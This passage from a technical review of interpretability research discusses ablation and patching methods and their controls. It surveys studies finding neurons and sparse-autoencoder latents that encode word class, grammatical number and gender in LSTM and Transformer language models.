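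Conversely, a network can rely on a class that no single unit represents well. Suppose determiners make up 10% of a text, and 100 units each average half a standard deviation higher on determiners than on other tokens, with independent noise. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, each unit has a purity of only 0.14. But the sum of all 100 activations separates the two groups by five standard deviations, and a halfway threshold on the sum gives a purity of 0.95. A later layer can compute this sum with one set of weights, so the network could handle determiners well using units that a search for pure units would miss. Open classes seem more likely to work this way. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* reports that verbs are spread over many more neurons than determiners or coordinating conjunctions.

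### Four ways to intervene

The common interventions differ in what they put in place of the unit's activation:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over some collection of text.
- Setting a unit to a chosen value replaces the activation with a number that the researcher picks.
- Activation patching replaces it with the activation the unit had on a different input.

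Zero is a natural "off" value for a sparse autoencoder latent, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that it has no special meaning for activations in general. If a unit's activation is 5 on determiners and 3 on everything else, later layers have never received a zero from it. Errors after zero ablation may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of information about determiners.

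With 10% determiners, this unit's mean is 3.2, much closer to its normal values. But the mean can also be a value that a unit never takes. For example, a unit that is always 0 or 1 could be set to 0.1. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, warns that both kinds of ablation can produce activations that never occurred in training. The mean also depends on the text used to compute it. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean ablation deletes only information that varies across that text. If a researcher averaged the unit over determiners alone, the mean would be 5, and the unit would still signal a determiner after ablation.

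Patching uses only activations that the network has produced. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers patching in activations from randomly chosen inputs to be probably the most principled kind of ablation. But a patch shows only the effect of what differs between the two inputs. The apple-tree and lemon-tree patch of GPT-2 Large's neuron 892, for example, could not show whether the neuron helps the network choose a determiner rather than another kind of word, because both sentences need a determiner. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that different ways of patching and of measuring the effect can lead to different interpretations.

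Setting a unit to a chosen value is the most flexible intervention, but also the easiest to overdo. If the output changes only when the unit is set to ten times its normal activation, the network can respond to the unit but may not use it on ordinary text.

### When other units take over

An ablation can also fail to show that the network uses a unit, because other units may do the same job. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers estimated which neurons contributed most to the next-word prediction on each of about ten million passages, grouped neurons that often appeared together, and tested the groups on new passages. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer. After "an", it promotes words that begin with a vowel. Switching the group off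 changes the model's most likely next word after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

To measure such changes, Shilov and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the intervention. It is zero if nothing changes. They tested 8,000 passages ending in "an":

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL | Average change in the top word's probability |
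|---|---|---|
| Zero the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Zero everything except four neurons that are among the most important on over 20% of passages | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Zero everything except those four and the six | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. The last row shows that the six selected neurons are nearly sufficient on their own, since the model keeps its predictions when only ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers remain. Oddly, removing the six alone does more damage than removing them along with almost all the others. Part of the 4.99 may therefore come from effects of the other neurons that the six normally offset.

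The researchers then removed neurons from the group of six, on 100 passages with the other neurons in the six layers already off. The mean KL was 0.06 with all six neurons and 4.56 with none. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even for the neuron that has by far the largest effect alone. Removing that neuron and a second one raised the KL to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. Someone who had ablated these neurons only individually would have concluded that the model uses none of them.

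The group also shows that a network can use a unit that does not represent a word class. Of the passages on which the full group passed the tests, 99.7% end in "an", so the group detects that word.

Later layers can also provide backup. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers above. After removal from any of the first seven layers, the new probes scored only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. The removal only prevented linear probes from reading the information, so later layers could rebuild it from what remained.

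### Controls

Almost any network performs worse if enough of it is removed, so a drop in performance alone is not evidence about grammar. Antverg and Belinkov zeroed neurons in multilingual BERT, which tolerated the loss of hundreds. When 600 to 700 of a layer's 768 neurons were zeroed, the model made many errors, mostly because it predicted meaningless punctuation. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one setting, zeroing selected neurons in the outputs of whole layers lowered performance generally and did not isolate grammatical knowledge.

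The minimum control is to ablate the same number of random units in the same layers, and to repeat this several times. A stricter control ablates units that are just as active and affect the output just as much, but do not match the class.

A test also needs a measure of performance on something unrelated. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six models, ablating neurons selective for language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. A determiner unit needs a narrower comparison, in which removing the unit should harm the choice between "the" and "a", or between "this" and "these", more than it harms the choice of a verb. Without such a measure, general damage can be mistaken for evidence that the network uses the unit. Saki Norouzi and colleagues, for example, counted how often the next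 word changed class after they disabled their part-of-speech neurons, so a nonsensical word of another class counted the same as a sensible one.

Researchers also have to decide whether to retrain the network after an ablation. According to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), ablation with retraining tests whether the network needs a neuron to learn something, while ablation without retraining tests whether it needs the neuron to use what it has already learned. Without retraining, ablating neurons for agents (the doers of actions) lowered performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but by only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, so a result from one model may not hold even for a larger version of it.

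### Units that react to broken agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran one of the broadest tests of this kind, covering 67 English grammatical phenomena in seven language models. For each phenomenon, a benchmark called BLiMP supplies 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the girls read" and "the girls reads". The researchers recorded the size of every unit's activation, ignoring its sign, on the last token of each sentence. They compared the two sets of sentences with a t-test,

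t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the mean size, s the standard deviation and n the number of sentences in each set. They kept the 1% of units with the highest t, which is 870 units in the Gemma model.

These units react to grammatical violations, which is different from marking a word's class. A perfect determiner unit would be active on "this" in both "this book" and "this books", and inactive on the last word of each, so its t would be zero and the search would miss it. A unit that the search does find might react to agreement errors at the end of any sentence, whatever the class of the last word.

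The selection was stable. When the researchers split the sentences for each phenomenon in half and searched each half separately, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, averaged over the models. The overlap expected by chance was 1%, and the overlap for randomly relabelled grammatical sentences was 1.03%.

They then selected units on one half and ablated them while the model judged the other half. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The table gives the average drop in percentage points:

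| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, 0.5% of units | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| Zero ablation, 1% of units | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Zero ablation, 5% of units | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| Mean ablation, 1% of units | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Zeroing a selected 1% of units does 4.5 times as much damage as zeroing a random 1%. At 5%, the gap almost disappears, because losing that many units is harmful whichever they are. Mean ablation also narrows the gap, so the strength of the evidence depends on the method.

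The models also differ greatly. The drop at 1% was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points instead of 7.61. Phenomena whose units were selected more consistently did not reliably show larger drops. Across the 67 phenomena, the correlation between the size of the drop and the overlap in units selected from the two halves was only 0.16, which is not statistically significant.

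Different kinds of agreement share many of these units. The table shows the average overlap between the units for pairs of phenomena:

| Kind of agreement | Same kind | Other kinds of agreement | Other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject and verb ("the girl reads") | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the girl saw herself") | 23% | 15% | 6% |

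Two of the determiner–noun tests shared 86% of their units, although the error comes from changing the noun in one test and the determiner in the other. Detecting only one of the two word forms could not explain this overlap.

To check whether the agreement units react to any odd word, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, keeping the sentence grammatical. The units for these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13% on average, less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement but more than the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. The agreement units are therefore not purely grammatical.

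Kryvosheieva and colleagues found signs of the same grouping in Russian and Chinese. In Gemma, English agreement units overlapped with Russian ones by 10% and with Chinese ones by 2%. The researchers acknowledge that further interventions are needed to show how much the shared units matter. One test would be to ablate the units shared by determiner–noun and subject–verb agreement, and check whether performance drops on both but not on other grammar.

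### Changing a translation through its neurons

Setting a unit to a chosen value allows a more demanding test, since the researcher can predict how the output should change. Bau and colleagues tried this in their English–Spanish translation network. They no longer chose neurons by agreement between networks, but by how well each one predicted the tense, number or gender of the Spanish word. To change a property, they set the best neurons on the English word to

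α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ is the neuron's average for the current value, such as past tense, and μ₂ its average for the desired one. With β = −1, α equals μ₂, and larger negative values go beyond it. For averages of 0.3 and −0.2, β = −3 gives −1.2, well past the usual level for the present tense.

| Change | Neurons set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present tense to past | 1 | 49% |
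| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

In one example, changing the tense neuron turned the Spanish for "supported" from *apoyó* into *apoya* ("supports"). The best setting for tense lowered translation quality by about two BLEU points, a modest drop. Many failures were partial successes, since only 256 of 3,235 present-tense verbs still had just a present-tense counterpart in Spanish, while 1,363 had no counterpart in either tense. Some of those 1,363 would probably have had none anyway, because translators often turn verbs into nouns.

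Adding more neurons did not improve the results for number or gender, which Bau and colleagues attribute to these properties being more spread out. A change counts as a success if the Spanish word has the desired property, even if the translation is bad. When they changed a number neuron's activation too much, "the interested parties" became *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless.

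Antverg and Belinkov used a stricter measure. They counted a change as correct only if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the property, such as "made" for "makes". They also compared zeroing neurons with shifting them towards the average for the other value. For 50 neurons linked to gender in Spanish, zeroing caused errors in 1% of predictions, and none of these errors was the same word with the other gender. Shifting the same neurons caused errors in 49% of predictions, and 37% of all predictions were the same word with the other gender. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the model did not use these neurons.

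However, the shifts were large. The top-ranked neuron moved by eight times the normal difference between the two averages, and the others moved by smaller multiples. The experiment shows that the model responds to these neurons in a gender-specific way, but it is weaker evidence of how the model uses them at normal activation levels.

The bell-curve ranking found the most informative small sets of neurons for probing, but it usually came last when the neurons were shifted. Ranking neurons by the difference between their averages usually came first. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. However, the comparison favours the ranking by averages, because the shifts are proportional to the same differences, so its top neurons also tend to move the most.

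### Removing part of speech from the whole representation

If a class is spread over many units, a researcher can try to remove it from all of them at once. Elazar and colleagues did this for BERT by training a linear probe to predict parts of speech and then deleting the direction it relied on. For a direction w of length 1 and a list of activations h, the new activations are

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

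With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), w · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score for h′ is zero, as it would be for any other starting h. A new probe may find another usable direction, so they repeated the process until probes did no better than always guessing the most common tag. As a control, they deleted an equal number of random directions.

They applied this to BERT's final layer and measured how often the model guessed a hidden word correctly. Removing 12 broad parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while random removal lowered it only to 55%. The classes differed greatly:

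| Class of the hidden word | Normal accuracy | Part of speech removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 82% | 17% | 84% |
| Conjunction | 78% | 4% | 73% |
| Particle | 96% | 19% | 96% |
| Verb | 47% | 35% | 45% |
| Noun | 43% | 34% | 39% |

BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example predicting "final" instead of "a".

The model did not always use information that probes could find easily. With the words visible, probes predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase. Yet deleting this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

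Their method removed a great deal. For a finer set of 45 tags it deleted hundreds of directions, although BERT's representation has only 768. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared it with two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, from the average of all other words to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear probe could use. The table shows word-prediction accuracy with the words visible, where BERT normally scores 94.1%:

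| Method | 12 tags removed | Random control | 45 tags removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 86.9% | 94.1% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 90.2% | 94.0% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With repeated probes and 45 tags, random deletion did more harm than deleting part of speech, which contradicts part of the original evidence. The newer methods support the original conclusion better because their random controls do almost no damage. Their effects are also smaller, which suggests that much of the original drop came from deleting other information.

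Determiners remained among the worst affected. Their accuracy fell by 68 percentage points with both newer methods, while accuracy on verbs did not change. The percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 34 determiners, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it agrees with what Elazar and colleagues found in a larger sample.

One explanation is that BERT relies on word class more for function words. Another is that there are so few determiners, and "the" is so common among them, that the direction for the class is nearly the direction for "the". Deleting that direction would then remove the word's identity along with its class. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could calculate the determiner direction without "the", delete it, and check whether BERT still predicts "the" correctly.

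## Units for singular and plural

English verbs agree with their subjects in number (singular or plural), as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The subject and verb can be far apart. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a network that predicts one word at a time must keep track of the fact that "keys" is plural while it reads "to the cabinet", which ends in a singular noun. Linguists call such an intervening noun an attractor because people sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake.

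Grammatical number can be isolated with minimal pairs such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet", which differ only in the number of the subject. If a unit's activation on "cabinet" differs between the two phrases, the subject must be the cause, because "cabinet" is spelled the same in both. If a unit instead responds differently to "area" and "areas", the difference in spelling could be the cause.

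### Measuring separation instead of purity

Suppose a unit switches on at a plural subject and stays on until the verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are", it is active on "keys", "to", "the" and "cabinet". Only one of the four tokens is plural, so the unit's purity for plurals is 0.25, even though it keeps the subject's number available for agreement. A unit that responded only to plural nouns would have a purity of 1, but it would be inactive when the network had to choose between "is" and "are".

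A better approach is to pick one position in the sentence and ask how well the unit's activations there separate plural subjects from singular ones. Cliff's delta measures this by comparing every value from the plural sentences with every value from the singular ones:

δ = (comparisons in which the plural value is higher − comparisons in which it is lower) / all comparisons.

Suppose a unit's activations just before the verb are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 after four plural subjects, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 after four singular ones. Of the 16 plural–singular pairs, the plural value is higher in 14 and lower in two, so δ is (14 − 2)/16, or 0.75. δ is 1 if every plural value is higher than every singular one, −1 if every plural value is lower, and about 0 if the two groups overlap fully.

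The area under the ROC curve equals (1 + δ)/2, where δ is Cliff's delta, which gives 0.875 in this example. The problem with rare classes does not arise here, because minimal pairs contain as many plural subjects as singular ones.

The measure depends only on the order of the activations, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10. It also doesn't account for which singular and plural sentences form a pair. If three nouns have activations of 1, 3 and 5 in the singular and 2, 4 and 6 in the plural, each noun's activation rises by 1, yet δ is only 0.33. δ also doesn't show whether the unit marks singular or plural. A unit with activations of 0 for singulars and 5 for plurals has the same δ as one with −5 for singulars and 0 for plurals. Telling these units apart also requires their activations on words that have no grammatical number.

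### Two number units in an English network

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the units that carry grammatical number from subject to verb. They used a pretrained language model with two layers of 650 LSTM units each, which had learned to predict the next word of English Wikipedia without specific training on agreement.

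The researchers generated sentences from short lists of words, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The easiest sentences had the form "the boy greets the guy", while others put adverbs, a name or a second noun between the subject and the verb. The researchers counted the network as correct on a sentence if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test each time.

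Two units stood out, 776 and 988, both in the second layer. The table gives percent accuracy on sentences with a second noun. A dash means accuracy dropped by less than ten points.

| Beginning of sentence | All units on | Unit 776 off | Unit 988 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

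Lakretz and colleagues call unit 776 the plural unit and unit 988 the singular unit because each matters for agreement only when the subject has that number. They were the only units whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to chance when the attractor's number differed from the subject's. On agreement sentences from real text, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. The researchers conclude that finding the singular unit required carefully constructed sentences.

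### How the units hold on to a number

An LSTM unit stores a value from one word to the next. At each word it computes a candidate for a new value and two gates between 0 and 1:

stored value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate.

Despite its name, the forget gate preserves the old value when it is at 1. A third gate controls how much of the stored value the rest of the network receives. To carry a plural across an attractor, a unit could behave as follows (the numbers are invented):

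| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

At "car", the candidate signals a singular noun, but the closed input gate keeps it out. If the gates were set as they were for "boys", the stored value would change to 0.9 and the network would lose the subject's number.

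The two real units follow this pattern closely. The plural unit's input gate opens for plural subjects and the singular unit's for singular ones, and each unit then holds its value past the attractor. The only difference is that the input gate stays partly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

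The singular and plural units each store their own number as a negative value. In both units, the output weights to singular verb forms and those to plural verb forms fall into separate groups. A negative value multiplied by a negative weight makes a verb form more likely, so the singular unit makes singular forms more likely through negative weights. The researchers saw no such grouping in two arbitrary units they checked for comparison.

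To find units that might time the gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model to predict, from the activity of all units, how many phrases were still unfinished at each word. Unit 1150 was one of the few with a very large weight in this model. Its activity rises between the subject and the main verb and drops sharply after that verb, even when a relative clause puts another verb in between. It has strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative connections to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, the number units therefore keep the number they have stored, and new nouns don't change it.

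Ablating the group of such syntax units lowered accuracy significantly in three of the four constructed conditions with a mismatched attractor, and the drop in the fourth narrowly missed significance. But unit 1150 was among the 1,300 units that the researchers ablated one at a time, and removing it alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so other units probably help control the gates.

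### Units that follow the last noun

Neither number unit is needed for "the boy greets the guy". To find out which other units encode number, the researchers trained a linear model to predict the subject's number from all units except those two. It worked for a few words, but when an attractor of the opposite number appeared, the area under its ROC curve fell from near 1 to near 0. The area would have fallen only to 0.5 if the information had disappeared, so the remaining units now encoded the attractor's number instead.

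Ten units in the second layer each track only the number of the most recent noun, and their output weights also separate singular from plural verb forms. Ablating these short-range units together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than ablating random groups of the same size. The network thus has two systems for tracking number, a robust one with two long-range units and a larger one made up of the short-range units. The long-range units almost always hold the correct number even when the network chooses the wrong verb, so the short-range units may cause those errors.

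The distinction between long-range and short-range units affects how researchers should search for number units. At the subject, both kinds could have a Cliff's delta near 1 or −1. If a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, then just before the verb the long-range unit would keep its delta, while the short-range unit's would change sign.

### Italian number and French gender

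A follow-up paper, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), repeated the search in 20 Italian-language networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In every network, ablating fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Ablating more units pushed accuracy below chance, meaning the networks chose singular verbs most of the time. The paper describes this as a default bias towards the singular.

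Of the 19 networks whose most important unit held number across the attractor, 12 had a unit that encoded only singular or only plural, as in English. The other seven had a unit that encoded both, such as unit 815 in one network, which took negative values for singular subjects and positive values for plural ones. All the networks were trained on the same text, so chance differences in their starting weights must have determined which scheme each one used.

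Grammatical gender allows a similar test. A French noun's gender usually can't be worked out from its meaning. "Robe" (dress) is feminine and "sac" (bag) is masculine, so "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue") needs the feminine form of the adjective despite the masculine attractor. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022) found that recurrent networks handled such agreement well but differently for singular and plural nouns, and suggested using ablation to find out why.

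Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, carried out that experiment on eight French networks with the same layout as the English one. Each had between one and five units whose removal seriously disrupted gender agreement, by over 40% in some sentences with an attractor. The same units mattered for adjectives and past participles, which suggests that they encode gender itself rather than a pattern specific to one kind of word. In the network they studied most closely, unit 1098 affects gender agreement in general and unit 870 mainly affects plural nouns, which may explain the earlier difference between singular and plural. Unit 958 seems to track sentence structure, much as unit 1150 does in the English network.

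Ablation harmed agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones, so masculine looks like a default in French. The Italian networks showed no such default. Removing three units left their accuracy on mismatched sentences near chance for both masculine subjects (0.56) and feminine ones (0.52). These studies therefore show a default gender less consistently than they show a singular default.

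### Searching Pythia-70M for number latents

Recurrent networks have to store the subject's grammatical number in some unit until they reach the verb. A Transformer can instead use attention to copy information directly from an earlier word. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced how Pythia-70M, a small six-layer Transformer, does this. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention and feed-forward component, and on the vectors the model uses to read words and score possible next words.

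The search first used a rough estimate to discard latents unlikely to affect the verb. It then kept those with a Cliff's delta above 0.7 or below −0.7 between singular and plural versions of the same sentences. Finally, it tested whether changing a latent changed the choice of verb.

For this second stage, Solinsky and Pakhomov used 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens. They wanted many verbs because a latent that affects "is" and "are" might have more to do with the progressive ("is going") than with number. Their measure, B, adds up log(P(singular form) / P(plural form)) over the verbs and gives more weight to likely ones. It also discounts interventions that change which verb the model produces, or whether it produces a verb at all.

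They then exchanged a latent's values between the two sentences of a minimal pair. The effect of lowering a plural latent is the share of the normal difference in B that the exchange recovers:

lowering strength = [B(plural sentence, latent at its singular value) − B(plural sentence)] / [B(singular sentence) − B(plural sentence)].

For example, suppose B is 1.5 for "the man in the park" and −1.0 for "the men in the park", a difference of 2.5. If giving the latent on "men" the value it has on "man" raises B from −1.0 to 0.5, the strength is that increase divided by the difference, 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Raising strength is the corresponding fraction when the latent on "man" is given the value it has on "men". A latent counted as important if either strength exceeded 0.2.

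### From the plural noun to the verb

Most of the subject latents that passed were high on plural nouns and low on singular ones. Many of them already exist in the word vectors, before the model has used any context. They are also partly specialised by meaning. Latent 108 is strongest on words for people ("women", "teachers"), latent 1173 mostly on words for objects ("lamps", "trucks"), and latent 365 on words to do with art, learning and religion.

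Solinsky and Pakhomov found three routes from the noun to the verb:

- When the subject is the last word before the verb, as "dogs" is in "the man that the dogs", the model needs no attention step to carry its number.
- In longer sentences, attention can copy the number straight from the subject to the last token before the verb. One attention head in the final layer accounts for 56% of the link between the main plural-noun latent and the main plural-verb latent.
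- A slower route first passes the number to the word right after the subject. A latent there that is high after singular subjects inhibits latent 429, which promotes plural verbs at the end of the sentence. A plural subject suppresses the inhibiting latent, so two negatives produce a plural verb.

In every set of sentences, the most important final effect of plural subjects was to suppress an output latent that favours singular verbs. Latents that directly promote plural verbs mattered less.

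The slow route also causes errors. After a plural main subject, the model copies latent 429 onto every token of the following clause. In "the lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but latent 429 still makes a plural verb more likely. Removing the latent from the last token strengthened the preference for a singular verb. This interference comes from the main subject, whereas the short-range units in the English LSTM follow the most recent noun.

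The researchers could not explain how attention finds the subject. They trained autoencoders on the vectors that determine where a head attends, but the resulting latents were about as likely as random directions to cut the noun–verb link by more than half when ablated (11.0% versus 11.6%). The study does not identify a counterpart to unit 1150.

### A latent that can change the verb but normally does not

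Latent 961 in the fifth feed-forward layer passed several early tests. Setting it by hand on the last token of phrases such as "the man that the dog sees" consistently made plural verbs more likely. But its normal values in these phrases follow the number of the embedded noun ("dog"), not the main subject ("man"). Pythia-70M therefore does not use it to make the main verb agree with its subject.

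Latent 961 has a clear effect, unlike a selective unit that the network ignores, but it carries the wrong information. Its direction favours plural verbs, so a high value promotes them whatever caused it.

Exchanging values within a minimal pair largely avoids the mistake. If latent 961 has the same value in "the man that the dog sees" and "the men that the dog sees", swapping the two values changes nothing, so no effect is attributed to the latent. Setting a latent to a value chosen by hand lacks this safeguard. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a candidate should also have clearly separate ranges of values for singular and plural when the model runs normally.

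### Effect sizes in three models

Solinsky and Pakhomov repeated part of the search in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Their quick screening missed important latents in these larger models, so they tested all 16,384 word-vector latents for Gemma and all 32,768 for Llama individually. The replication covers only the word vectors, not the three routes to the verb. The table shows the strongest latent in each model:

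| Model and latent | Sentence type | Lowering it on plural nouns | Raising it on singular nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 97 | the men in the park | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | the men that the dog sees | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | the man that the dogs | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b, 533 | the men in the park | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | the men that the dog sees | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | the man that the dogs | 1.10 | 0.37 |
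| Llama-3.1-8b, 440 | the men in the park | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | the men that the dog sees | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | the man that the dogs | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Each of the larger models has one dominant plural latent for all three sentence types, while Pythia has seven or eight plural latents of more similar strength. Only one word-vector latent in the three models, a Llama latent with a strength of 0.32, is high on singular nouns.

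### One marked number or two values

Solinsky and Pakhomov interpret these results as evidence for a privative system, in which plural nouns have a mark and singular nouns have none. In a two-valued system, singular nouns would have their own mark. Linguists have long described the plural as the marked number, and the researchers cite studies in which plural nouns produced more brain activity than singular ones.

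The first of the two pieces of evidence is that lowering a plural latent usually works better than raising it. But this is weaker evidence about how the noun encodes number than it seems. If later layers just added up the contributions of all latents, lowering and raising would have equally strong effects under either system. The asymmetry must come from how later layers combine the latents. Suppose two latents are both at 1 on plurals and 0 on singulars, and the model produces a plural verb only if both are on. Lowering either one on a plural noun then stops the model from producing a plural verb, while raising only one on a singular noun does nothing.

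Pythia's results somewhat fit this explanation. For "the men that the dog sees", the lowering strengths of its eight latents add up to 3.60, far more than the whole difference between singular and plural, while the raising strengths add up to 0.79. Llama relies more on a single latent, and raising works better than lowering in that model. Gemma also has a single dominant latent but shows the same asymmetry as Pythia, so the explanation is incomplete.

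The scarcity of singular latents is better evidence, although an autoencoder could produce it from a two-valued code. For example, a model might put singular nouns at −1 on some direction, plural nouns at +1 and other words at 0. The autoencoder could have one latent for both "dog" and "dogs" that contributes −1, and a plural latent that contributes +2. It would then correctly reconstruct "dog" at −1 and "dogs" at −1 + 2 = +1. Singular nouns would need only one active latent, so training for sparsity would favour this arrangement over separate singular and plural latents.

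This can also be tested on neurons, without an autoencoder. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) reduced most of the agreement mechanism in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. Replacing their activations with those from the other sentence of a minimal pair moved the model's choice of verb 83% of the way to the other number. Ten of the neurons act on the subject. Their activations are high on plural nouns and similar on singular nouns and words that are not nouns. Cliff's delta leaves out this comparison with numberless words, which supports a marked plural in at least one model.

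The case for two values is stronger closer to the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that one attention head in Gemma 2B writes the subject's number along a single direction. A neuron that reads this signal has a negative activation after singular subjects, which promotes "is" and "has", and a positive activation after plural subjects, which promotes "are" and "were". Adding the direction to the head's output, or subtracting it, flipped the number of the predicted verb both ways, even in Spanish sentences when the direction came from English ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that Solinsky and Pakhomov tested, the same intervention weakened both numbers but completely reversed only the plural, so even a two-valued signal can be easier to change from plural to singular than the reverse.

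A network can also favour the singular without any unit for it. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied the English LSTM with the two number units. They divided each prediction into the part that came from the subject and the part that came from the network's bias terms, which are constants that do not depend on the input. The table gives the percentage of correct verb choices:

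| Beginning of sentence | Full network | Subject only | Bias terms only | Without bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

The bias terms alone nearly always produce a singular verb, so a plural verb needs evidence from the subject. It is less clear whether singular subjects also supply evidence. Without the bias terms, the network still chose the right verb for 60.5% of singular subjects, but another way of dividing up the contributions gives only 14.3%. Removing the singular unit reduced accuracy on these sentences to 54.2%, which suggests that singular subjects do supply some evidence. If singular were only the absence of a plural, removing that unit should have done little harm.

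Word frequency does not explain the singular default in any simple way. Plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the network's training text as singular ones, partly because "greet" is also the form used after "I", "you" and "to". For pronouns, Jumelet and colleagues found a masculine default, which does match the more frequent form, since "he" is nearly four times as common as "she". They did not count singular and plural subjects, whose frequency might matter more than that of verbs.

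The Pythia models favor singular verbs before they learn agreement. Yao and colleagues found that after 512 training steps, Pythia-1b and ten versions of Pythia-410m chose the singular form almost regardless of the subject. By step 2,000, the smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, but grammatical number was still spread over many neurons at the subject's position. In Pythia-1b, an estimated 555 of them were needed to account for half of the effect, compared with 31 at the end of training. The main attention head also changed, although accuracy hardly changed. A researcher looking for number units at step 2,000 could therefore have concluded that the model had no small set of them.

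The results fit a mixed system better than a purely privative one. The plural is the marked value on nouns in the Pythia models and probably in Gemma, while the signal that reaches the verb can have two values. Whether a network learns a two-valued unit seems partly accidental, since only seven of the 20 Italian networks had one, yet all 20 defaulted to the singular when damaged.
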